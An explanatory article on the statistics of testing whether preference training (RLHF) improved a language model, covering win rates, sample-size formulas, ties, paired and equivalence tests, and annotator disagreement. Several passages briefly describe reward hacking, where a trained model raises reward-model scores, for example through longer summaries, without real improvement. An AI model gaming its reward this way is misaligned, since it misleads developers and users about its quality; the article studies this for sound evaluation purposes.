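# Testing whether preference training improved a model: sample size, annotator noise, correlated ratings and reward hacking

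## How preference training works and what a test of its gain asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main form of preference training, trains a language model to produce outputs like the ones people choose when they compare two side by side. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of three kinds of post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The other two are instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

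To check whether training improved a model, developers usually show people pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from a baseline, and ask which they prefer. The baseline is usually the model before training. The trained model's win rate is the share of choices it receives, excluding ties. This rate is easy to compute but hard to interpret, mostly because of how the training works.

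### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the recipe that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and that Lambert treats as canonical. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, which produced the starting model. Then, for each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. A comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better, so a ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36.

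The team used these training comparisons, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second language model altered to take a prompt and an output and return a single number. In the last stage, the starting model wrote outputs for about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the starting model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward model replaced the contractors in this stage, so no person judged the outputs.

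The score is not the only thing that training maximises. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, wrote the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability that the model in training gives to that output, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the start, and β sets its strength. If the model has become ten times as likely to produce some output as it was at the beginning, that output costs it 2.3β. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It also keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model learned to give scores, because further away the scores may be worthless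 and the model can raise them without improving, which is reward hacking.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation, follows from the same penalised objective, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book. Whether training worked is the same question for both approaches.

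### What a reward model can learn from choices

A rater who picks one output over another does not say by how much it is better. To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every output i a score rᵢ and supposes that a rater prefers i to j with probability

P(i over j) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(rᵢ) + e^(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 0.24 gives 56%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the raters' choices most probable. Training does this by lowering the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula assigns to the rater's choice.

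The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the level of the scores. The added constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, since both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and two outputs with close scores may both be excellent or both be poor. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of the contractors' own example answers.

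Public leaderboards use the same arithmetic. On Arena, a website where users vote between the outputs of two anonymous models, the top two models scored 1527 and 1520 in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, a 7-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of about 51%, whatever the two scores are.

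The formula also simplifies by giving each output a single score for all raters. Liu and colleagues note that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that a reward model that ignores these differences can end up fitting no particular rater.

### Why the test needs fresh comparisons

The labels used to train a model cannot also show that training worked. Most of them compare outputs from other models. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their training comparisons from earlier, supervised models, so few of the labels cover the final InstructGPT's outputs. Reward model scores for the new outputs cannot show that training worked either, because training optimizes for those scores, so they would rise whether or not people liked the result.

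The labels also contain mistakes, made for example when a rater is tired or misreads a prompt. A reward model learns some of these mistakes along with the real pattern, and the language model is then trained towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Reward models easily overfit, which means they learn details of the sample that do not hold outside it. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit. A test on the same labels would count reproducing the mistakes as success.

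Setting aside part of the old comparisons deals only with the accidents. Accuracy on the reserved part still measures how well the reward model judges the old models' outputs. As Liu and colleagues point out, optimisation moves the language model towards outputs that were rare or absent in that data, and accurate predictions on the old outputs do not guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones.

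For this reason, people run separate tests comparing the finished model with the baseline. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Their contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. When the team added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompts, the figure fell to 71%, give or take 4, even though InstructGPT was the same in both tests. A win rate depends on both models, so a weak baseline makes a high one easier to get.

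### A small test: 56 wins in 100

Many differences between models are much smaller than that. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research and runs its own model ranking, reported in July 2026 that one of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models had fitted head-to-head win rates of 57% and 61% against the other two. Suppose a developer collects 100 test comparisons with no ties, and the trained model wins 56.

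That 56% estimates the win rate over an unlimited number of such comparisons. Liu and colleagues define this true win rate as the probability that a rater prefers the trained model's output, averaged over the population of prompts and the outputs each model might write. The margin is δ = p − ½, where p is the true win rate, so a true win rate of 56% is a margin of 0.06. The test measures the evidence against the null hypothesis, which is that p = 0.5 and raters have no overall preference. Lee (2026) sets up the problem this way in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, with p ≠ 0.5 as the alternative, so evidence that the trained model is worse also counts as a finding.

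If the null hypothesis holds, each comparison is a coin toss. A hundred tosses give 56 or more heads, or 44 or fewer, about 27% of the time, so the p-value is 0.27. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Those assumptions include the null hypothesis, but also that the comparisons are independent and that nobody picked this result out of several because it looked good. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant when the p-value is at most 0.05, which takes at least 61 wins in 100 comparisons. The developer should fix this cut-off in advance.

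A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are equal, so a p-value of 0.27 does not mean there is a 27% chance that they are. A result that misses the significance cut-off does not show that they are equal either. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a systematic review of 55 studies, found that errors of this kind were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

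A confidence interval is more informative. It contains all the values of p that a test would not reject at the chosen cut-off. For 56 wins in 100, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 66%, so the data are compatible with a slight loss, no gain or a large gain. If the procedure's assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals it produces over many studies contain the true value, but 95% is not the probability that any particular interval does. The range of 3 points either side of InstructGPT's 85% is an interval of this kind.

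Power, which should be calculated when planning a test, is the probability that the test will detect a margin of a given size when that margin exists. If the true win rate is 56%, the chance of reaching the 61 wins in 100 needed to detect the gain is about 18%, so the test would miss it more than four times in five. Lee estimates that 90% power requires about 731 comparisons, and argues that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few judgements rather than equal models. An observed win rate of 56% in 1,000 comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.0002 and an interval from 53% to 59%.

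Greenland and colleagues also list the mistake of assuming that a significant result is important, which is easy to make with large samples. With 20,000 comparisons, for example, a win rate of 51% has a p-value of about 0.005, but few users would notice the difference.

### Three things that "the gain is real" can mean

In the better case, 560 wins in 1,000, chance in which comparisons were sampled is a poor explanation for the result. But a developer who says the gain is real may mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

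The most modest claim, a preference claim, is that raters of a given kind prefer the model on prompts of a given kind. It requires enough fresh comparisons, with raters and prompts that fairly represent the populations in question. The claim covers only those populations, so a careful developer tries to widen them. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT models put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and found no significant change. Even so, more than 96% of their dataset was English, and they described the model as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

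The method claim is that the training method reliably produces models that raters prefer, which goes further than the preference claim. Training depends partly on chance, including the order of the data, the outputs the model samples and the comparisons the raters make. A second run of the same method would give a different model, whose true win rate might be 52% or 60%. The interval from 53% to 59% doesn't account for this variation, because it covers only what fresh comparisons of the same model would show. Testing the method claim takes several training runs, each with its own test, because even a million comparisons on one model are a single observation of the method. Raters preferred all three sizes of InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is some support, but models of different sizes can't show how much repeated runs at one size would vary. This variation matters to a laboratory that intends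 to use the method on its next model, but not to a customer choosing between two finished models.

Another claim is that the model has higher true quality, meaning whatever the raters were supposed to judge, such as correctness or usefulness. For a single model, this quality claim requires the preference claim and evidence that the raters' choices follow quality, but not repeated training runs. More comparisons of the same sort do not provide that evidence, because a mistake that all raters share is present in every label. Stiennon and colleagues knew of this problem from earlier work on learning from human feedback, where the raters had in effect judged something other than what the researchers wanted, and the models learned to write summaries that raters scored highly but researchers thought fairly poor. In response, they trained and monitored their own raters until the raters agreed with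 researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Even so, their models had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, leaving the larger model at about 65%. This adjustment is debatable because a longer summary can be better by covering more of the post, and comparisons alone cannot settle whether to adjust for length.

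Measurements that do not depend on which output people preferred can help show whether quality improved. Ouyang and colleagues checked how often models made up information in tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, and found it in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. This supports the claim that quality improved, but only for one aspect of quality and one trained model. To make the same claim for the training method, a developer would need such measurements on several training runs.

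## Testing a win rate and calculating the number of comparisons

A count of wins and losses for one trained model can test the preference claim, that raters of a given kind prefer it to the baseline. The standard methods for a proportion apply if the comparisons are independent and the developer fixed their number in advance. A developer who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result will too often find a gain that does not exist.

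### The sign test and the Wilson interval

In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a spoken dialogue model partly by reinforcement learning and compared it with the original model. Three raters listened to both models' answers to each of 80 test items, without knowing which model had produced which, and chose the better answer or called a tie. The majority decided each item, and an item with no majority counted as a tie. Overall, the trained model won 55 items, lost 14 and tied 11.

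The sign test, also called the exact binomial test, drops the ties and treats the other 69 items as coin tosses. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of exactly k losses in n items is C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The p-value adds up the probabilities of 14 or fewer losses, then doubles the sum to include equally lopsided results in favour of the original model:

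p = 2 × [C(69, 0) + C(69, 1) + … + C(69, 14)] / 2⁶⁹ ≈ 0.0000007

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the result. The team was right to count 80 items rather than 240 votes, because three votes on the same pair of answers are not independent. But the win rate then reflects the majority votes of three raters, which usually favour the better-liked model more strongly than a single rater would.

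The observed win rate is 55/69, or 79.7%. The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) and n is the number of comparisons. Here it runs from 70.2% to 89.2%. Its weakness is that it calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. With 20 wins in 20 comparisons, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, although 20 comparisons cannot establish that the model always wins.

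The Wilson interval avoids this problem by calculating a separate standard error for each candidate value p₀ of the true win rate. It keeps every p₀ for which

|p̂ − p₀| ≤ z √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p₀, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval for the spoken dialogue model is 68.8% to 87.5%, slightly closer to 50% than the Wald interval. For 20 wins in 20 comparisons, it is 84% to 100%. *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned to find themes in text, uses Wilson intervals for its win rates because they are more accurate in moderate samples and near 0% or 100%.

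The choice between a Wald and a Wilson interval hardly matters when the win rate is in the middle of the range. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that people chose answers from its preference-trained model 39.1% of the time, with three other models as alternatives, and gives a Wald interval of 29.9% to 48.3% based on 107 judgements. The Wilson interval would be 30.4% to 48.6%. Both are about 18 points wide, and only more judgements would narrow them much.

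### How many comparisons a test needs

The sample-size formula follows from two requirements. If the models are equal, the win rate in n untied comparisons has a standard error of √(¼/n) = 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore finds a significant difference when the observed win rate is more than 1.96/(2√n) above or below ½.

Now suppose the true margin is δ. The observed margin varies around δ with almost the same standard error, because p(1 − p) changes little near one half: it is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.2475 at 55%. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, δ must lie 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, since a normally distributed quantity falls less than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. For 90% power, the figure is 1.28. Hence

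δ = (z for significance + z for power) / (2√n)

and, solving for n,

n ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² / (4δ²)

With the usual 5% two-sided test, the required number of comparisons is 1.96/δ² for 80% power and 2.63/δ² for 90%. (The 1.96 is (1.96 + 0.84)²/4, and its resemblance to the significance cut-off is a coincidence.) The table gives the results, rounded up.

| True win rate | Margin δ | Untied comparisons for 80% power | Untied comparisons for 90% power |
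|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.01 | 19,623 | 26,269 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,906 | 6,568 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 197 | 263 |

The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin (the win rate's distance from 50%), so halving the margin quadruples the number. With 200 comparisons, a laboratory can test for a 60% win rate but is unlikely to confirm one of 52%, which is about how close many competing models are.

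The formula is a good approximation. For a win rate of 65% and 90% power, it gives 117 comparisons, close to the figure of about 114 calculated in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models that grade medical answers. The exact sign test needs slightly more comparisons than the formula gives, because wins come in whole numbers. With 100 comparisons, a cut-off of 60 wins would give a false-positive rate just above 5%, so the test requires 61, which lowers the rate to 3.5% but also reduces power somewhat.

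A common mistake is to choose n so that the expected margin would just reach significance. An observed win rate of 55% becomes significant at about 385 comparisons. But if the true rate is 55%, the observed rate will fall below it half the time, so a study of that size has only 50% power. *SFT-TA* makes a related mistake. It calculates that 100 paired outputs can reliably detect a true win rate of 70%, but then requires an observed rate above 70% to declare a gain. A model with a true win rate of exactly 70% would fail that requirement slightly more than half the time.

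The same formula gives the smallest margin that a test with n comparisons can detect with 80% power, which is 1.40/√n. That is 0.14 (a win rate of 64%) for 100 comparisons and a little over 0.04 for 1,000.

### What small studies have reported

Language researchers were slow to adopt this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a major conference in the field. It found 117 comparisons between a new model and its best baseline, in 41 papers, and 69% of these used 100 items or fewer. People rated outputs on a scale in these evaluations, so the table above does not apply to them directly. In simulations based on several large rating datasets, the most common design, three raters and 100 items, had too little power to detect differences smaller than a fifth of the scale, given the rater and item variation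 typical of most of those datasets.

When power is low, results that reach significance also tend to exaggerate the preference. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A test with 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, and a test with 25 people detects it about 30% of the time. With 25 people, significance requires at least 18 votes, or 72%, so every significant result overstates the true 65%, and the average significant result is about 76%.

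When the true margin is very small, a significant result can even favor the worse model. If a model's true win rate is 51% and many developers each run 100 comparisons, about 4% of them will find a significant difference, and roughly a quarter of those results will favor the worse model. If the published results are mainly significant ones from small tests, they will therefore include overstated gains and some losses reported as gains.

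In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) concluded, more optimistically, that 50 inputs are enough to establish which of two summarisation models people prefer. They collected human rankings for 100 news articles from each of three datasets, then drew 1,000 random samples of 50 from each set of 100. The overall preference in every sample was the same as in the full 100.

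For lopsided comparisons this agrees with the formula, which gives 80% power to detect a 70% win rate with 50 comparisons. On one dataset, raters preferred GPT-4's summaries to another model's 79% of the time, and a win rate that high takes only about 24 comparisons to detect. But the resampling cannot support the conclusion for close models, because the samples all come from the same 100 articles. They show how well part of the data agrees with the whole, and if the 100 articles happened to favour the wrong model, the samples would tend to favour it too. One pair in the study had an overall win rate of 54%. If each article counts as one comparison, the Wilson interval for that result runs from 44% to 63%, so even all 100 articles did not settle which model people preferred. Shaib and colleagues left open how many inputs are needed to estimate the strength of a preference.

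### Ties

The table counts only untied comparisons. If a share t of all comparisons end in ties, the total needed is the table's number divided by 1 − t. In public votes on Arena, Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 untied votes, rising to 21.1% for pairs whose win rates were within 10 percentage points of 50%. At a tie rate of 21.1%, detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes about 1,332 comparisons, about 1,051 of them untied.

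Some evaluators count each tie as half a win for each model instead of dropping it. This makes almost no difference to the requirement, as a short calculation shows. Give a win a score of 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. If the win rate among untied comparisons is ½ + δ, the average score over all comparisons is

(1 − t)(½ + δ) + t × ½ = ½ + (1 − t)δ

so the ties shrink the margin by a factor of 1 − t. They also shrink the variance, because a tie scores exactly the average that the null hypothesis predicts. The variance of one score under the null hypothesis is (1 − t)/4 instead of 1/4. Putting both into the formula gives

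N ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² × (1 − t) / [4(1 − t)²δ²] = (z for significance + z for power)² / [4δ²(1 − t)]

which is the total for dropped ties. In the spoken dialogue data, counting ties as half lowers the trained model's score from 79.7% to 75.6%, but the observed margin is 4.94 standard errors from zero under both methods.

Lee concludes instead that counting ties as half-votes raises the number of judgements needed. Lee gets this result by putting the smaller margin into a formula that still assumes a variance of 1/4, which overstates the total by a factor of 1/(1 − t).

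The larger figure would be right for a test in which raters may not call a tie and guess at random when they see no difference. Random guesses shrink the margin as much as ties do, but they add as much variance as any other vote. If 21.1% of pairs are indistinguishable, the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate at 90% power rises from 1,332 to about 1,690. Allowing ties therefore usually reduces the number of comparisons needed, though a forced choice can recover some information if raters lean slightly towards one output in pairs they would have called equal.

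Excluding ties makes a gain look larger. If raters judged 80% of the pairs to be ties, a win rate of 60% without ties means that the trained model won 12% of all comparisons and lost 8%. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately, as Chen and colleagues did, lets readers calculate the win rate with or without ties.

### Scoring both models against a common reference

Developers sometimes compare the trained model with the baseline indirectly, by comparing each with the same third model or with human-written answers. They then ask whether the trained model has the higher win rate against this reference. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries in this way. The difference between the two win rates needs its own test because both come from the same prompts.

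For each prompt, let the difference D be the trained model's score minus the baseline's, where a score is 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing to it. D is then 1, 0 or −1. Its average is the difference between the two win rates, and its variance determines the sample size:

N ≈ (z for significance + z for power)² × Var(D) / (difference in win rates)²

If the win rates are p₁ and p₂, and γ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt,

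Var(D) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2γ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

A positive correlation reduces the variance of the difference because some prompts are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and subtraction removes this shared difficulty. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in 40 comparisons of models on benchmark questions with right or wrong answers. Accounting for the pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. With preference labels, how much pairing reduces the number of comparisons needed depends on how strongly the two sets of choices correlate, which a developer has to estimate from similar data.

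When responses are scored 0 or 1, the usual significance test is McNemar's, which uses only the prompts on which the two models' scores differ. If the trained model succeeds on *a* of these prompts and the baseline on *b*, the test statistic is (*a* − *b*)²/(*a* + *b*), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This is the large-sample form of the sign test, with prompts on which both models succeed or both fail treated as ties.

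*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example outside preference training, a check of whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written, harmed a model's answers. On 52 of the 6,000 questions, only the watermarked model wrote in the wrong script, and on 39 only the unmarked model did. With a small correction for whole numbers, the statistic is (52 − 39 − 1)²/91 = 1.58, which gives a p-value of 0.21. The other 5,909 questions do not affect the result.

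Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in planning a paired test. With success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation γ of 0.30, Var(D) is 0.3273, so 80% power requires 7.849 × 0.3273 / 0.05² ≈ 1,028 prompts. Someone with only a calculator for unpaired samples might multiply its answer by 1 − γ to allow for the pairing. If the calculator gives 736, this shortcut gives 515, about half the correct number.

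The error arises because 736 accounts for random variation in only one model's success rate, while the difference between two rates includes variation from both. The full unpaired requirement is about 1,470 prompts per model, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives nearly the right answer. A study with 515 prompts would have about 51% power instead of 80%. Kotawala proves that the shortcut gives close to half the correct number whenever the two rates are close, which is when planning matters most. Calculating Var(D) directly avoids the problem and also works for graded scores.

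The correct formula worked on real data. Kotawala took three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points, drew 1,000 random samples of the calculated size for each pair, and ran McNemar's test on every sample. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of samples, against a target of 80%.

Even with paired analysis, comparing two models through a common reference takes many more labels than comparing them directly. The example needs 1,028 prompts with two comparisons on each, or 2,056 labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 65% and 60% against the same reference imply that the first model would beat the second about 55.3% of the time. Detecting that difference in a direct test takes about 694 labels. A common reference makes more sense when a developer has many models to rank or already has the baseline's results.

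The choice of test can also determine whether a borderline result is significant. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054. A developer who runs both and reports the one that favours the new model has a false-positive rate above 5%, so the plan should specify the test as well as the number of comparisons.

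### Showing that two models are equally good

Sometimes a developer hopes to find no difference, for example after making a model cheaper to run. A non-significant result does not show that there is no difference. Calculating power afterwards from the observed win rate does not help, and Card and colleagues advise against it. The calculated power depends only on the p-value, so a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a power of about 50% whatever the sample size.

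For an equivalence test, the developer first chooses Δ, the largest difference between the models that would not matter. Unlike in an ordinary test, the null hypothesis is that the models do differ, by at least Δ in one direction or the other. Rejecting it is evidence that they are equivalent within that range. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks separately that the difference is below Δ and above −Δ, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

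Sander and colleagues used both kinds of test on the watermark. Three raters compared answers with and without it for each of the 6,000 questions in five languages. By majority vote, the watermarked answers won 643 times, lost 620 times and tied on the other 4,737 questions. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.54, but that alone doesn't show how large the difference could be.

For the equivalence test, the team set Δ at 5 percentage points of all questions, including ties. The watermarked answers were ahead by (643 − 620)/6,000, or 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 1.4 points, well inside the limits of ±5 points. The same test showed equivalence for four of the five languages and narrowly failed to show it for Arabic.

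The strictness of such a test depends on how the developer defines Δ. With 79% ties, a difference of 5 points over all questions is equivalent to an untied win rate of 62%, which would count as a large gain in most model comparisons. If the limits were instead untied win rates of 45% and 55%, the combined data would still pass, with a 90% interval of about 49% to 53%, but none of the five languages would pass separately. Chinese, for example, had only 158 untied questions, and its interval reaches almost 60%.

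Sander and colleagues defend counting all questions by arguing that a tie is direct evidence that raters could not tell the answers apart. That is reasonable for most of the ties, but in 706 of them the three raters gave three different verdicts, which is evidence of disagreement more than of equal quality.

Equivalence tests also need large samples. If two models are equal, showing that the win rate lies between 45% and 55% takes about 857 untied comparisons for 80% power and 1,083 for 90%, slightly more than detecting a 55% win rate. The requirement rises quickly if the true rate is 51% or 52%, because the confidence interval must be narrower to stay below 55%.

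### Choosing the margin to plan for

These calculations all require a margin that the developer does not yet know. Lee recommends estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 untied judgements and using the result in the formula. The figure of 731 comparisons for a 56% win rate comes from one such example, with a pilot of 50 judgements.

A pilot of 50 comparisons cannot estimate a small margin, because the standard error of its win rate is about 7 points, larger than the 6-point margin in Lee's example. For 28 wins in 50 comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval is 42% to 69%. If the true win rate were 69%, the main study would need about 73 comparisons for 90% power. If it were 51%, the study would need more than 26,000, and if it were below 50%, there would be no gain to detect.

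Suppose the true win rate is 56%. About a third of pilots with 50 comparisons will show a win rate of 60% or more. For those pilots, the formula gives at most 263 comparisons, and a study of that size has at best about an even chance of detecting the true margin. Nearly a quarter of pilots will show 50% or less, and the developer may abandon a model that people prefer. Going ahead only after a promising pilot makes it more likely that the study will have too few comparisons, because promising pilots tend to overestimate the margin.

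A better starting point is the smallest margin that would change a decision. If a developer would replace the current model only for a win rate of at least 53%, then 80% power requires 2,181 untied comparisons, and a lucky or unlucky pilot does not change this number. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible values, which shows what the study could detect if the gain is smaller than hoped. If the required number exceeds the budget, the developer learns this before paying for labels and can look for cheaper evidence or decide that so small a gain is not worth confirming.

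Pilots are still useful for finding unclear instructions and for estimating the tie rate well enough for planning. If 10 of 50 pilot comparisons are ties, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, but the factor 1/(1 − t) changes only from about 1.1 to 1.5 over that range. The margin is much harder to plan with because the formula divides by its square, and the estimate from a small pilot is often indistinguishable from zero.

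## What annotator disagreement does to the test

The sample-size formula uses the margin in raters' choices, which can differ from the margin in true quality because raters sometimes pick the worse output. Two people comparing the same pair of outputs commonly disagree about a quarter of the time. Some of this disagreement only increases the number of labels a test needs, but some can change what the test measures or bias the result towards one model.

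### How random errors shrink the margin

Suppose one output in every pair really is better, and each rater picks the worse one with probability ε, the label error rate. Suppose also that raters err independently and equally often whichever model wrote the better output. Let q be the share of pairs in which the trained model's output is better. The trained model wins a comparison when its output is better and the rater is right, or when its output is worse and the rater is wrong. Its win rate p is therefore

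p = q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(q − ½)

If a model is better on a fraction q of prompts and raters pick the worse response with probability ε, the model's win rate exceeds ½ by a margin of (q − ½)(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.16, a model that is better on 55% of prompts wins only 53.4% of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so rater errors multiply that number by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 2.2 here.

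Nobody can observe ε directly, but it can be worked out from the agreement rate a, the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same output. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = 1 − 4ε + 4ε² = (1 − 2ε)². The multiplier is therefore 1/(2a − 1). The table shows its effect on a test with 80% power, for a model that is better on 55% of prompts.

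| Agreement rate | Label error rate | Multiplier | Untied comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 785 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 1.7 | 1,309 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 2.2 | 1,707 |
| 71% | 0.18 | 2.4 | 1,869 |
| 63% | 0.25 | 3.8 | 3,019 |

The multiplier applies only if the developer starts from a margin in quality. A margin measured on raters' choices already reflects their errors. Lee defines the margin this way, so the formula n ≈ 2.63/δ² needs no correction. If earlier data suggest a win rate of 53.4%, the ordinary formula gives about 1,700 comparisons for 80% power. Multiplying by 2.2 would count the raters' errors twice and raise the total to about 3,700 comparisons, more than half of them unnecessary.

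### Agreement rates in practice

In the early work on preference training, agreement between raters was mostly 72% to 77%. The raters hired by Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 72% of the training comparisons they shared. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied their training data and 77.3% among a second group who supplied none.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported only about 63% agreement, but this was between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The multiplier of 3.8 assumes that both groups err equally often. If their error rates ε₁ and ε₂ differ, the agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). If the researchers had always been right, the crowdworkers would have been wrong 37% of the time, and the multiplier for the crowdworkers' labels would be nearly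 15.

Recent agreement rates are similar, even with expert raters. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected three expert labels on each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports and found 71.4% agreement. It also reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. When raters choose each side half the time, kappa for two options equals 2a − 1, so the multiplier is 1/kappa. Overall kappa was 0.428, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. Kappa was 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts, so under the simple model a test on arts questions would need about 45% more labels than one on legal questions.

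A published agreement rate can mislead if it counts ties or comes from filtered data. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts agreed 55.0% of the time when a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as disagreement, and 82.9% under a more lenient count. The paper says the lenient count gives such pairs half credit, but that could raise the rate to at most 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from some other rule. The formula needs the agreement rate among pairs where both raters chose a side, so neither figure should be used in it.

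Filtering labels also has a large effect on measured agreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 after collecting three to five labels per pair, keeping the three that agreed most, and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. Their version of kappa also penalises small disagreements only lightly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every label for HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, and found 0.39 by the same measure, although they inferred preferences from separate ratings of the two outputs. A test that uses every label should be planned with an unfiltered agreement rate, because a filtered rate like 0.89 would make it seem that almost no inflation is needed.

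### Why close pairs are harder

Raters probably make fewer mistakes when the difference between two outputs is large. If the error rate were the same for every pair, the 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' raters would imply an error rate of 16.4%. That would limit any model's win rate to 83.6%, even if its output were better every time. Yet InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The sampling error of 3 points could account for the excess, but only if InstructGPT was better on nearly every prompt.

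The Bradley–Terry model has this property. The multiplier would be 1.7 if the scores differed by 2 in every pair, 4.7 if they differed by 1, and about 70 if they differed by 0.24.

Researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, but about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model. Those rates imply multipliers of 1.7 and 3.3. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* also found lower agreement when the systems compared were similar in quality.

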